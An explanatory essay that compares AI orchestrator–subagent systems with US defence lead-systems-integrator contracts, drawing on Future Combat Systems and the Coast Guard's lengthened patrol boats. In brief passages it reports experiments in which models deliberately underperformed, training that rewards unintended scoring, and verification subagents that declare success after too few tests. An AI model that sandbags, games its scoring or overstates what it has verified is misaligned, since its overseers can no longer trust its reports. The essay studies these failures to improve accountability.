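# AI orchestrators and their subagents: accountability and cross-component failure in the light of lead systems integrator contracting

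## What lead systems integrators and AI orchestrators do

A lead systems integrator (LSI) is a contractor that a government customer hires to define a large system, buy its parts from other firms, combine them and often test the result. An AI orchestrator is an AI model that divides a task, assigns the pieces to other AI agents and combines what they return. US defence agencies used LSIs for some of their most ambitious purchases of the 2000s. Orchestrators are much newer, and by 2026 the main AI coding tools supported them. In both arrangements, the customer or user deals with one coordinator and sees little of the workers below it. In both, the product can fail even though every part passed inspection. Government auditors examined the older contracting cases at length, which makes them a useful comparison for the AI cases.

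### The lead systems integrator

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition* (2010), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a lead systems integrator (LSI) as a contractor, or team of contractors, that carries out a large and complex defence purchase. An LSI may write the requirements, develop technology, choose and manage the suppliers, do construction work, and test and validate the result. Few LSIs did all of this, but the role is broader than an ordinary prime contractor's because it includes deciding what to buy and from whom. The typical purchase was a "system of systems", a collection of vehicles, ships or aircraft that a computer network links into one larger system. The two best-known examples are the Army's Future Combat Systems, with Boeing and Science Applications International Corporation as integrator, and the Coast Guard's Deepwater programme, with a joint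 venture of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin in that role.

Congress wrote two types of LSI into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006, and the defence procurement regulation carries the same pair in *209.571-1 Definitions*:

- An LSI *with system responsibility* is the prime contractor for developing or producing a major system, but when the customer signs the contract, nobody expects this firm to do a large share of the building itself, whether of the whole or of its main subsystems. It delivers the whole and builds little of it.
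- An LSI *without system responsibility* holds a contract for services. Its main purpose is to perform acquisition functions "closely associated with inherently governmental functions", which means work that sits right next to the decisions only public officials may take.

Real contracts fitted these definitions loosely. The Department of Defense reviewed 60 contracts in 2006 and found 21 contractors of the second type. The other 39 contracts met only some of the conditions of the first type. The label covers a range of arrangements, so finding out what a given LSI did requires reading its contract. Congress has since barred newcomers from the role on major defence systems, with effect from October 2010, according to a note to the U.S. Code's *Contracts* section on integrators.

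Agencies turned to integrators largely because they had concluded that they lacked the people to do the work themselves. The Congressional Research Service cites the Defense Department's own figure that the defence acquisition workforce shrank by more than half between 1994 and 2005, while the size and scope of defence purchasing grew. The Service describes the full set of reasons for the shortage as "not altogether clear" and acknowledges that the systems themselves had become harder to buy. Supporters of LSIs also argued that private firms knew fast-moving commercial technologies better than any agency did.

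GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) gives the Army's reasons for hiring Boeing in 2003. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.) The Army saw three weaknesses in itself. First, its culture was divided. The infantry, armour, artillery and aviation communities had each developed their own requirements and weapons, and attempts to join the results together afterwards had gone badly. Second, the Army knew armoured vehicles well but had too little expertise in software and networks. Third, it was short of people. Separate programme offices for each vehicle or aircraft would each have needed a full staff, and the Defense Department's civilian workforce had fallen by 38 percent between 1989 and 2002. (That figure covers all civilian staff, not only buyers, so it does not conflict with the steeper fall above.) The Army also hoped that an integrator with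 no guaranteed place in production would put its best effort into development and open the lower tiers of suppliers to more competition.

The Army wanted an integrator partly to prevent failures between parts. But a customer without the staff to integrate a system is also short of staff to judge how well someone else has integrated it. The Congressional Research Service adds that most senior officers rotate every three years, which further reduces the customer's knowledge.

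The customer also had a contract only with the LSI, not with the subcontractors. GAO calls this extra tier "a layer of separation" between the Army and the firms developing the platforms. The Army thought it needed this layer as a single point of communication. The layer reduces visibility, meaning how much a customer or coordinator can learn about the work below them beyond what others choose to report. Observers told Congress that the government might see too little of programme costs, the studies an LSI used to choose a mix of systems, its choice of suppliers and how well the systems performed together.

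Some of them also objected to self-certification, in which the party that did the work states that it meets its requirements. In their view, this "can equate to no real certification". The alternative is an independent check, which is a test or review by someone who neither did the work nor gains if it passes.

### An orchestrated run, step by step

An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine or a file editor until it has finished. A subagent receives one piece of work from an orchestrator, does it in its own context and reports back. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likens the orchestrator to a team lead. Its example is an automated review of a proposed change to a program, in which four subagents each look for one type of problem: security holes, missing tests,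 poor style or conflicts with the program's architecture. The details below come mostly from Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, and other products differ in some details.

The orchestrator plans how to split the job and which pieces to keep for itself. In the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 (quoted on the weblog of software developer Willison, 2025), the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory because anything past 200,000 tokens would drop out of its context window. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, and a token is a fragment of text, often most of a word.

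For each piece of work, the orchestrator writes a brief, a message that sets the subagent's task. In Anthropic's research system, a brief had to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. For the security check, the orchestrator might name the changed files, ask for a list of flaws in order of severity, permit reading but not editing, and leave questions of style to another subagent.

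A new subagent in Claude Code has its own context window, which does not include the user's conversation with the orchestrator or the files the orchestrator has already read. It receives its own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. An earlier remark by the user therefore reaches the subagent only if the orchestrator puts it in the brief. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. Each subagent can have its own tools and permissions, and can run on a cheaper model. By default, up to 20 can work at once. A subagent may also start its own subagents, as a subcontractor may hire further subcontractors, down to three layers below the main conversation.

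When a subagent finishes, it sends a final report to the orchestrator. Its search results, logs and dead ends stay in its own context window, which is the main attraction of the design but also means that detail gets lost. Claude Code scans the report for text that imitates the tool's own messages and attaches a header stating that instructions inside the report carry no authority from the user. These measures guard against commands hidden in the report but do not test whether the findings are right. In one permission mode, a separate classifier also reviews the subagent's work and report before delivery. Claude Code saves the full trace of messages, tool calls and outputs in a separate file, which it deletes after 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

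In the synthesis step, the orchestrator reads the four reports and writes one review. This is the first time all four sets of findings are read together. The security subagent may have found a login flaw that undermines the architecture subagent's analysis. Anthropic points out that the orchestrator must recognise this dependency itself and route the information to where it matters. It can resume a finished subagent with its history intact and ask it another question, but it must first notice that there is something to ask.

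### When the design is worth its price

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the mainstream tools that support this way of working. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends it in three situations: when material from one subtask would clutter the context for the next, when pieces can run in parallel, and when specialised tools or instructions help. In other cases the company advises using a single agent. It says it has seen teams spend months on elaborate designs when better instructions to one agent would have worked as well.

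In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Its 2025 figures, as quoted by Willison, were about 4 times the tokens of an ordinary chat for a single agent and about 15 times for a multi-agent system. The multi-agent figure is a little under four times the single-agent one, near the low end of the range. Much of the excess comes from repeated reading. In a code-translation task, *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) found a simple loop cheaper than a team of parallel agents, because every agent on the team had to read the same background material before working on one small file.

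Whether the extra tokens improve the work depends heavily on the model. Ding and colleagues ran eight models on 166 workplace tasks, with and without subagents available. Delegation raised the average cost of a task by $0.10 to $4.20 for almost every model, but for Kimi-K3 it lowered the cost by $0.40 and raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points. Most of the openly available models succeeded more often with subagents, while the two closed models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more and did worse. GPT-5.6-Sol used subagents on 93.5 percent of the tasks that the researchers had marked as needing none. When delegation turned a success into a failure, the cause was more than half the time a subagent's failure carrying through to the final result.

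A fairer comparison lets the single agent spend as much money as the group. *SwarmBench* (2026) did this on four tasks with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the group still did better on three, which suggests that dividing the work itself helps, at least for a weaker model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, more cautiously advises staying with one agent until the work reaches a definite phase of broad exploration where parallel search is clearly better.

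### Matching the roles

People who design these systems already borrow from the study of human organisations. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat the relationship between orchestrator and subagent as hierarchical delegation. In their account, delegation transfers responsibility and authority along with the work, and so involves accountability, the duty to explain a result and bear the consequences. They apply the principal–agent problem, which arises when someone entrusts a task to a party with different motives, and the idea of "span of control", the number of workers one manager can effectively oversee. They also warn that a subagent may be reluctant to challenge a bad request, as junior staff sometimes are with senior colleagues.

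| What the role involves | In LSI contracting | In an orchestrated AI run |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the system and pays for it | Customer, such as the Army or the Coast Guard | User, a person or company |
| Divides the work and joins the results | Integrator | Orchestrator |
| Does one piece | Subcontractor | Subagent |
| Checks from outside | Auditor, such as GAO | Monitor, a person or separate program that reviews the trace or the output |

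The comparison is rough in places. Claude Code's main agent writes much of the code itself, and a contractor that did the same would fall outside the first statutory type of LSI. The match is weakest in the last row. GAO reports to Congress, and neither the Army nor Boeing sets its questions. The closest equivalent in an AI run is often a verification subagent, which only tests the main agent's work, but the main agent starts that subagent and gives it the criteria. Anthropic recommends using verification subagents and says their most significant weakness is declaring success after only one or two tests pass.

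AI subagents differ from subcontractors and other contractors in at least four ways. First, a contractor works for profit and can gain by steering work towards its own divisions, while a subagent earns nothing. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed. Training can also reward a model for scoring well in ways its designers never intended. Second, a customer can sue a company because it is a legal person, but an AI model is not one, so responsibility has to fall on some person or firm. Third, an AI run can leave a complete log of every message and tool call, while no shipyard keeps such a complete record of its work. Fourth, subagents are often copies of one model, whereas subcontractors are separate firms with separate habits. In Claude Code, for example, a subagent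 that a user defines runs by default on the same model as the conversation that started it.

### Failures that no single part shows

A cross-component failure is a failure of the whole system caused by how its parts fit together, and it can happen even if each part passes its own check. Suppose an orchestrator divides a clinic's booking service among several subagents, and one builds the calendar while another builds the reminders. If the calendar stores appointment times in Greenwich time and the reminder program reads them as local time, a patient in Chicago will turn up at the wrong hour even though both components passed their own tests.

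A simple calculation shows how common such failures could be. Suppose that each of the four parts is right 95 percent of the time, that each of the six interfaces, one for each pair of parts, fits 95 percent of the time, and that all ten events are independent.

- All four parts pass in 0.95⁴ of runs, about 81 percent.
- All six interfaces fit in 0.95⁶ of runs, about 74 percent.
- The whole works in 0.95¹⁰ of runs, about 60 percent.

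About 26 percent of the runs in which every part passes still fail, and these failures make up more than half of the total. Better parts would not fix this, because even four perfect parts with the same interfaces would work together only 74 percent of the time. The problem grows with the number of parts, because *n* parts have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten parts have 45 pairs, and if every pair had to fit, the whole would work about 6 percent of the time. Sensible designers avoid this by ensuring that most parts do not interact with most others.

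The 26 percent figure assumes that interface faults are independent, which is doubtful. If the 95 percent figures hold but the faults always occur together, perhaps because one vague sentence in the plan misleads every subagent, only 5 percent of the runs with four good parts fail. If the faults never coincide, 30 percent fail. The 26 percent figure is therefore near the top of the possible range. Using copies of one model could move it either way, since the copies may all make the same mistake, or may all happen to choose Greenwich time and fit together perfectly.

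The clinic example also shows why failure attribution, or identifying which agent caused a run to fail and at which step, is hard. The calendar and the reminder program each meet their own specifications. The coordinator is at fault, either because it left time zones out of the brief or because it didn't compare the two parts when it combined them.

Four questions therefore apply to any failure of this kind, whether in a patrol boat or a codebase. Who detected it (the coordinator, a worker, an outside checker or a user)? What could the coordinator see at the time beyond the workers' reports? What existing check could have caught the fault, and was it independent of those who did the work? Who answered for the result?

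## The Army's Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was the largest purchase the US Army had ever planned. The Army wanted to replace most of its combat equipment with new crewed vehicles, robotic vehicles, drones, sensors and missile launchers, and to link them through one wireless network. Boeing began work as integrator in May 2003 and shared the role with its subcontractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). In April 2009 the Secretary of Defense cancelled the vehicles, and the Defense Department later ended the whole programme. Congress had ordered GAO to report on FCS every year, so what the Army knew, and when, is well documented.

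### What Boeing had to join together

For decades the Army's heavy units had been slow to ship overseas, while its light units arrived quickly but lacked firepower. An FCS brigade was meant to be light and to survive with less armour by using information to see and hit the enemy first, as GAO explained to a House subcommittee in March 2007. Each crew's safety would therefore depend on sensors, radios and software that other teams were still inventing.

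GAO described the scale of the programme in its June 2007 audit of Boeing's role (GAO-07-380). Fourteen major systems had to be developed at the same time, within strict limits on size and weight, using at least 46 critical technologies. As many as 170 programmes outside FCS had to coordinate with it, and about 100 network interfaces would connect it to the rest of the Army and the other services. The software would run to an estimated 63 million lines of code, more than three times the amount for the Joint Strike Fighter. The Army had first allowed about five and a half years for all this, less than a single weapon usually takes. GAO later told a Senate subcommittee that the software estimate had begun at 33 million lines and had passed 114 million by June 2009.

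Linking each pair of the fourteen systems separately would have taken 91 links. The designers instead connected every system to one body of shared software, the System of Systems Common Operating Environment (SOSCOE), which would do for the brigade roughly what Windows does for a personal computer. This design needs only one link per system, but a fault or delay in SOSCOE affects every system at once. GAO concluded that the success of FCS depended on SOSCOE.

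The program had 14 systems in 2003, 18 after a restructuring in 2004, and 14 again in early 2007, when the Army dropped or deferred four to save money. Army officials said their initial assessment had found little difference between a brigade with 14 systems and one with 18. GAO could not see how removing four systems could have so little effect on the brigade's performance. Either the four systems had never added much, or the Army did not yet have a reliable way to measure what each one contributed.

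### How the Army lost sight of the work

To work across the extra contract tier, the Army and Boeing ran FCS through joint teams, each with a lead from Boeing or SAIC and a co-lead from the government. An integrator official told GAO that the team developing the network had 28 integrator representatives for every one from the Army. The ratio was about 15 to one on the crewed-vehicle team, where the Army had more expertise. These figures exclude subcontractors' staff and count support contractors on the Army's side, so the government's own employees made up an even smaller share.

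After the cancellation, the Army commissioned an outside study of what had gone wrong, and the researchers interviewed many former officials. Government co-leads at the lower levels said they had felt outnumbered. Under the 2003 agreement, the integrator's decision stood while a dispute went to a higher team, and officials said people rarely escalated one. One Army official on the vehicle programme recalled having "zero authority" to challenge the integrator's lead. Some middle managers feared that passing on bad news would hurt their careers, and senior leaders on both sides wanted to keep the partnership harmonious. People tend to remember their warnings more clearly after a failure, and officials in the top two tiers remembered good working relations. But the two accounts are compatible, because if problems stalled at the lower levels, senior officials would have had less to disagree about.

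US law requires major weapon programmes to report regularly on their cost and progress. Several FCS systems were large enough to qualify as major programmes on their own, but the Army ran them as one programme, so its reports generally covered FCS as a whole and gave decision-makers less information about each system.

The same thing happened to the cost and schedule figures that 25 partner firms sent to Boeing, at first monthly and later weekly. Boeing combined them into overall scores that gave every firm equal weight, whether its component was critical or minor. If 24 firms had done all the work planned to date and the firm building the most important component had done only 60 percent, the average would have been 98.4 percent. In fiscal year 2007 the programme scored 100.4 percent for cost and 99.1 percent for schedule, both above the Army's target of 95. The scores compared the work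 with the current plan, which managers rewrote after every major change. FCS could therefore appear on schedule throughout, even though the preliminary design review for the whole system slipped from late 2004 to May 2009.

Boeing also lacked information about parts of the system. The brigade's network depended on two radio and communications programmes that neither Boeing nor the Army's FCS office controlled. For several years the managers of those programmes stopped their engineers from talking to FCS engineers for fear that news of technical trouble would spread. By 2009 FCS teams had explored fewer than half of the interfaces they needed with outside programmes.

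The Army saw more of how suppliers were chosen on FCS than it usually does. A prime contractor normally brings its own suppliers, but the Army made Boeing hold competitions for the next tier and kept a veto over the winners. Army officials also took part in choosing the maker of a system to protect vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades, a firm four tiers down. GAO thought this involvement had benefited the programme and recommended considering it for future ones. It let the Army insist on common engines and sensors across the vehicles, which prevents some mismatches. But it did not show whether the suppliers' designs would work together, and GAO noted that the Army might share the blame if a supplier it had helped choose did badly.

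### Who was left to check

The Army was both Boeing's customer and its teammate, which gave it a stake in defending decisions it had helped to make. In 2004 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, warned of a tension between the two roles and called for independent monitoring of cost, schedule and performance.

The difficulty was clearest in testing. On most programmes, the Army's test command runs or monitors the tests during development and then carries out its own tests under field conditions. On FCS, a combined test organisation led jointly by Boeing and the Army managed prototype testing. Boeing recommended the number and type of prototypes to build. The test command was part of the organisation but relied on Boeing to plan and conduct enough development testing and to correct any faults found. Some Army testers doubted that they could stay independent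 while working so closely with the integrator, and GAO questioned whether Boeing was too involved in testing its own solution.

Boeing was also a supplier. The unit serving as integrator wrote SOSCOE itself, with the Army's approval. Boeing then awarded a different Boeing unit a competitive subcontract for another essential piece of software, the display that would show soldiers battlefield information. The contract that replaced the original agreement in 2006 barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for any more FCS subcontracts, but Boeing kept these two pieces of work. If a vehicle had failed to exchange data with the rest of the brigade, the fault might have been in the vehicle maker's software or in SOSCOE, and Boeing, which wrote SOSCOE, might well have led the investigation.

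The Office of the Secretary of Defense was outside the partnership and could have provided an independent check. In May 2003 its acquisition chief approved the start of development, although department policy called for all critical technologies to be mature and none of the 49 then listed was. The official recognised the problem, listed tasks the programme had to finish to continue, and ordered another decision review to be held 18 months later, but that review never took place. Cost and schedule roughly doubled in the following years. Until Congress intervened, the office planned no other decision meeting before production, when programmes are extremely rarely cancelled.

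In 2006 the office produced an independent cost estimate 24 to 43 percent higher than the Army's, but it let the Army keep using the lower figure. Federal law also requires the Secretary of Defense to reassess a programme and certify it to Congress if its unit cost rises past a set threshold. By the Army's count, the total cost of FCS had risen 76 percent. The department attributed nearly all of the increase to changes in the programme's scope, which did not count towards the threshold, so no reassessment followed.

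Even the technology ratings lost their independence. Independent assessors produced them in 2006, but a year later the FCS programme office rated the technologies itself and reported that the number of mature ones had doubled. GAO called the increase good progress but noted the change of assessor. The programme office was in effect certifying its own work, a practice that did more visible damage in the Coast Guard's patrol boat programme. Congress eventually restored an outside check by ordering a formal decision in 2009 on whether FCS should continue.

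### Armour, weight and aircraft

In the crewed vehicles, a shortfall in one part spread through the rest of the design. The Army wanted to fly them in the C-130, a medium-sized transport aircraft, so it limited their weight to 24 tons. At that weight a vehicle could not carry enough armour to meet the separate survivability requirement. The Army had been counting on an advanced lightweight armour, which it was developing outside Boeing's contract, but the armour protected less well for its weight than expected. The Army then let the vehicles grow to as much as 29 tons, which meant they needed the C-17, a much larger aircraft.

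This could happen without anyone building a faulty part. Vehicle designers could have met the 24-ton limit, and the C-130's capacity had not changed. But once the armour fell short, no vehicle could meet the weight, protection and transport requirements together.

GAO later gave the starting weight as 19 tons. The Army had two limits, one of 19 tons for a vehicle prepared for a C-130 flight and a higher one for a vehicle fully equipped to fight, which may explain the difference. According to the after-action study, the Army kept the 19-ton limit even as the estimated weights rose past it, and never changed the formal C-130 requirement. To preserve that limit, officials relaxed other requirements, including those for making a vehicle ready for combat after landing, which weakened the reason for flying it in.

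The Army ran the armour work and knew how it was going. Boeing and its subcontractors analysed the requirements for the whole system, so they were well placed to notice that three of those requirements no longer fitted together. The two sides discussed the problem in their joint teams, and the Army made the final decision. In this instance the partnership worked as the Army had wanted, catching a cross-component failure before anyone built a fleet of vehicles. GAO credited the Army with facing difficult trade-offs.

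The combined effect of such decisions on the brigade was harder to judge. In March 2007 GAO gave the example of dropping one type of munition. The brigade would become less lethal, and its vehicles might have to fire more than once at each target. If so, they would be exposed for longer and would have to carry more ammunition and fuel, which would add weight and slow their deployment. Trade-offs that were each sensible might together leave a brigade that no longer justified its price. An independent review could have examined this risk, but the one planned for late 2004 had not happened.

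The consequences for Boeing were slight. The Army had been responsible for the armour, so the integrator did not have to answer for the extra five tons. GAO warned that if other technologies fell short, the Army could keep changing the requirements to match what was possible, in which case development would continue and the Army would get less for its money.

### Paying for effort

Boeing's 2006 contract was worth $17.5 billion: $15.2 billion in costs and up to $2.3 billion in fees. Like most research and development contracts, it required the contractor's best efforts but did not require a working product. If FCS fell short despite those efforts, the Army would still reimburse Boeing's costs and might still pay the full fee.

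About half of the fee was fixed, and the rest was an incentive fee divided among nine events in the schedule. The table groups GAO's published amounts by the main milestone at the end of each period.

| Fiscal years | Final milestone | Incentive fee | Fixed fee | Share of total fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | Preliminary design review | $482 million | $702 million | 52.0% |
| 2010–2011 | Critical design review | $463 million | $278 million | 32.5% |
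| 2012–2015 | Verification complete | $199 million | $155 million | 15.5% |

At the critical design review, a design should be stable enough for engineers to release 90 percent of the drawings for manufacture. By then Boeing could have earned over 80 percent of its fee, and the Army would have paid roughly 80 percent of the contract's costs. Prototypes would not show how the systems performed, separately and together, until after the review. Across 26 completed weapon programmes, development costs grew by about 28 percent, and almost 20 percentage points of that growth came after the critical design review. The last event on the FCS schedule, the completion of verification, carried less than 2 percent of the incentive fee.

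The Army rewarded activity at the early events. One, worth about $100 million, required an updated analysis of how effective the force would be, but the criteria did not specify how effective it had to be. The Army set the criteria for each event only in the year it fell due, and could move unfinished work to a later event along with its money. When the 2004 restructuring raised costs and lengthened the schedule, the Army accepted responsibility for the changes, measured Boeing against the new targets and paid the full incentive fee at the next event.

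The Army chose this design because it wanted the integrator to put sound engineering processes in place early, which officials noted some past programmes had spent too little on. It also believed that contractors neglected development because they made most of their profit in production. A firm is also unlikely to accept a fixed promise to deliver technology that nobody has yet invented. These arguments support paying for effort at the start, but they do not explain why so little of the fee depended on the finished system working. GAO later told the Senate that in 2008 the Pentagon's acquisition chief had found the fixed fee too high and had objected that industry could collect most of the incentive money before demonstrating an integrated system.

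A tougher fee schedule might not have helped much. The after-action study observed that the Army took part in so many decisions that Boeing could always point to some government action as a cause of poor performance. It was hard to withhold payment because the partnership made it hard to determine who was responsible for a failure.

### The Pentagon's reply

The Defense Department accepted all four recommendations in GAO's June 2007 audit but disputed its description of the arrangement. Nextgov's *Army, FCS integrator relationship troubles GAO* reported on the day of the audit's release that a Pentagon official called the relationship "typical of a prime contract for a major system". The official said this was because Boeing did a substantial part of the development work itself, including SOSCOE. The department also complained that the auditors had confused the Army's operational requirements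 with the design specifications that Boeing derived from them.

GAO clarified its wording on the second point and conceded that the label was partly a matter of opinion, since "lead systems integrator" had no universally accepted definition. But it stood by its view that FCS was unusual. Boeing was managing, on the government's behalf, work that would normally have been several separate programmes. It also performed a smaller share of the total work than other large prime contractors did, and was not directly developing any of the hardware. GAO's argument is the stronger one. Writing SOSCOE did make Boeing look more like an ordinary contractor, but it also gave Boeing an interest in defending one of the parts whose fit it was responsible for judging.

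GAO saw advantages in the close relationship between the Army and Boeing. Daily collaboration let them make faster, better-informed decisions and adjust when priorities changed. An agency that keeps its distance from a contractor may wait six months between reviews and then find that work needs redoing. GAO also praised the decision to design the network from the start instead of assembling it later from separate systems.

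### Cancellation and what remained

Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled the vehicles in April 2009, a few months before the decision that Congress had ordered. They would have cost more than $87 billion. Gates doubted their requirements and the maturity of their technology, and said that the designs did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, where no battlefield intelligence then achievable could replace armour. He also objected to the contract, whose fee structure, according to GAO, gave the government little leverage to control costs.

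The Army had spent $8 billion on FCS by March 2007. By mid-2009 it had used about 60 percent of its planned development money and time, but it had only reached the preliminary design stage and had not fielded an FCS brigade. Boeing's original agreement and the contract that replaced it were together worth $20.8 billion. If the development budget was at least that large, the Army had spent more than $12 billion by mid-2009.

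Some of the work survived. The Army planned to give its 73 existing brigades some of the equipment and part of the network, starting with items such as unattended ground sensors. A task force of soldiers had been testing this equipment since early 2008 and was good at finding faults and suggesting design changes. Gates also announced a new ground combat vehicle that would draw on the successful parts of FCS. However, reusing the work brought its own integration problems. In 2008 the Army had trouble fitting even a small part of the network to its current forces, because their equipment had not been designed for such a network. The tests up to mid-2009 had also used stand-ins for the equipment that the Army meant to produce.

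### How much the integrator explains

The after-action study, published in 2012, put less blame on Boeing than on immature technologies, unstable requirements and a timetable that forced teams to do everything at once. It concluded that Boeing, the integrator, had generally met expectations, brought leading firms and good engineers into the programme, and provided the services in its contract. Most of the changes to budget and schedule came from decisions by the Army and the rest of the government. The study also cautioned that the programme ended before the critical design review, which would have been the main test of the arrangement.

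The timetable did particular harm to integration. In an orderly project, engineers first settle what the whole must do and then derive a specification for each part. To save time, FCS managers let Boeing sign contracts for major components before that first stage was finished. Teams then wrote specifications for the whole and for some of its parts at the same time. These did not always match, and the rework was expensive. An AI orchestrator would make the same mistake if it briefed its subagents before finishing its plan. The researchers doubted that better engineering at the start would have saved FCS, but thought it might have exposed the problems sooner and at lower cost.

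Boeing shares some of the blame. Program officials typically doubted that it was committed enough to acting on the government's behalf, and some subcontractors saw it as a competitor that controlled their access to information. Its managers preferred to keep people motivated rather than dwell on problems. The Army had too few engineers to test Boeing's proposals or argue against them.

On this evidence, the armour would have fallen short under any contract, so the use of an integrator did not cause the technical failure. It did delay the moment when someone outside the partnership had to confront the problems, and it left the government paying for them. GAO had reached a similar view in 2007, when it advised treating any proposal for a lead systems integrator as a warning sign, because such a proposal suggests that the government is attempting something it lacks the capacity to manage.

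The department's response was weaker than the legal limits that Congress placed on such contracts. GAO closed two of its four recommendations as implemented because of the cancellation, including the one to tie Boeing's fees more closely to actual demonstrations, and closed the other two as not implemented. One of those two had asked the department to study what FCS implied for its ability to manage purchases of this kind. The department had agreed, but GAO judged that it had not done enough to limit contractors' role in managing programmes or built up enough staff to manage without them.

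## The Coast Guard's lengthened patrol boats

Future Combat Systems ended before the Army had a complete brigade to test. The Coast Guard's Deepwater programme, from the same period, did put boats to sea, where their hulls began to buckle. Deepwater was a $24 billion plan to replace or modernise the service's ships, aircraft and communications over 25 years. In June 2002 the Coast Guard gave the job to Integrated Coast Guard Systems (ICGS), a joint venture of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin. Northrop took charge of the ships and Lockheed of the aircraft and electronics.

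### An integrator with full technical authority

ICGS had more freedom than Boeing. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the Coast Guard's parent department, told Congress that the Coast Guard acted only as an expert "advisor" on design, and that ICGS had no duty to follow its advice even when the advice was right (Skinner, 2007, *Statement of Richard L. Skinner*). The Army had kept a veto over suppliers, but the Coast Guard's contract did not guarantee it one.

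The Coast Guard had also loosened its design standards. It had drawn up 1,175 of them for its new cutters with the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), an independent body that sets rules for shipbuilding. When the bidders complained that these would raise costs, it turned 85 percent of them into guidance and let each team pick alternatives. ICGS could then certify its own compliance with the standards it had picked.

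Fred Moosally, the Lockheed executive who chaired ICGS, denied that the Coast Guard had given up control. At a May 2007 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Deepwater* (2007), he said that Coast Guard officials sat on the joint teams and made the final decisions on equipment.

Bidders had to keep spending below $500 million a year, which left no money for new patrol boats early in the programme. As a stopgap, ICGS proposed to lengthen the Coast Guard's 49 existing 110-foot boats by 13 feet. Each would get a stern ramp for launching a small boat, an improved pilothouse and better electronics. ICGS subcontracted the hull work to Northrop, which subcontracted much of it to Bollinger Shipyards in Louisiana, the builder of the original boats. Three contracts therefore separated the Coast Guard from the engineers who calculated whether the lengthened hull would be strong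 enough.

### The strength calculation

A hull at sea bends like a beam as waves lift one part and leave another unsupported. Engineers measure its resistance to bending by its section modulus, a figure in cubic inches that depends on the shape and thickness of the hull's cross-section. The greatest stress in the metal equals the bending moment divided by the section modulus, so a hull with half the modulus is under twice the stress in the same waves. Lengthening a boat raises the bending moment, so the lengthened boat might be too weak even if the old hull and the extension were each sound.

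In September 2000, almost two years before it signed the contract, the Coast Guard warned ICGS and Bollinger that a longer hull would suffer more stress, that nobody had analysed whether the increase was acceptable, and that the old hulls had deteriorated significantly. Six days later Bollinger replied with a section modulus of 7,152, more than twice the ABS minimum of 3,113.

Judge Davis (2014) set out the later history in *United States of America v. Bollinger Shipyards, Incorporated*, writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case was at an early stage, so he had to take the government's allegations as true, and no trial ever tested them.

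| Date | Section modulus (cubic inches) | What Bollinger did with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | 7,152 | Gave it to the Coast Guard; the calculation assumed thicker plating than the boats had |
| August 2002 | 2,836 | Kept it in-house |
| August 2002 | 3,037 | Used it in an internal draft of the strength report |
| September and December 2002 | 5,232 | Gave it to the Coast Guard in the initial and final reports |
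| After September 2004 | 2,615 | Recalculated it as the true figure, after a hull had buckled |

Bollinger produced the three middle figures on or about the same day by running one program with different inputs. Every run contained errors. In the run that gave 5,232, one input was 16,000 times too large. According to the report, a Bollinger naval architect performed the calculation, the firm's chief naval architect checked it and a vice president approved its release. All three men worked for the yard that would lose the job if the answer was bad.

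The true figure was half the one the Coast Guard received, so the hull would be under twice the stress the report implied. It is less clear how far the true figure fell short of the standard. It was 16 percent below 3,113, the minimum the appeals court used. But the trial judge noted in *United States of America v. Bollinger Shipyards, Inc., et al* (Vance, 2013) that Bollinger's September 2002 report gave the minimum as 2,714, a change the government never explained. The true figure was less than 4 percent below that minimum, and both of the results Bollinger kept in-house would have met it. This weakens the idea that the yard needed an inflated number to meet the standard. The yard might still have wanted one, since a fall from 7,152 to about 3,000 would have raised questions.

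### The outside reviews that did not happen

In late August 2002 Bollinger's chief executive told colleagues that an ABS official was willing to review the design independently and in confidence. A vice president advised against it, writing that the contract did not require the review and that it would cost money and take up engineering time. The chief executive replied that "adverse results" could make the conversion uneconomical. He also worried that ABS would persuade the Coast Guard to demand a review without Bollinger's input, "and the result is we BLOW the program". Bollinger declined the offer. On 28 August, the day after the chief executive's reply, Northrop authorised Bollinger to start the conversion.

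Coast Guard officials questioned the drop from 7,152 to 5,232 at a design review in October. Bollinger told them that ABS would check the calculation, and said in December that it had hired ABS to review compliance. ABS never checked the calculation. The contract required ABS certification, but the Coast Guard accepted the first boat, the *Matagorda*, in March 2004 without confirmation that ABS had looked at the hull's strength.

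James Anton, the Northrop executive responsible for Deepwater, told the House hearing that ABS had examined the design of the hull extension and the new deckhouse, monitored key parts of the work and issued a letter of approval. His account is compatible with the government's, because ABS approved the additions but nobody independent checked the strength of the whole lengthened hull.

Anton also pointed out how much the Coast Guard had seen. Its staff made up 23 of the 46 people at the preliminary design review and 34 of the 75 at the critical design review, and it kept an office at the shipyard. Before the first review it received 14 analyses and 23 drawings. The officials at these meetings had many documents, but the strength figure in them came from one source. A joint team from the Coast Guard, Northrop and Bollinger reworked that figure only after the first hull had failed.

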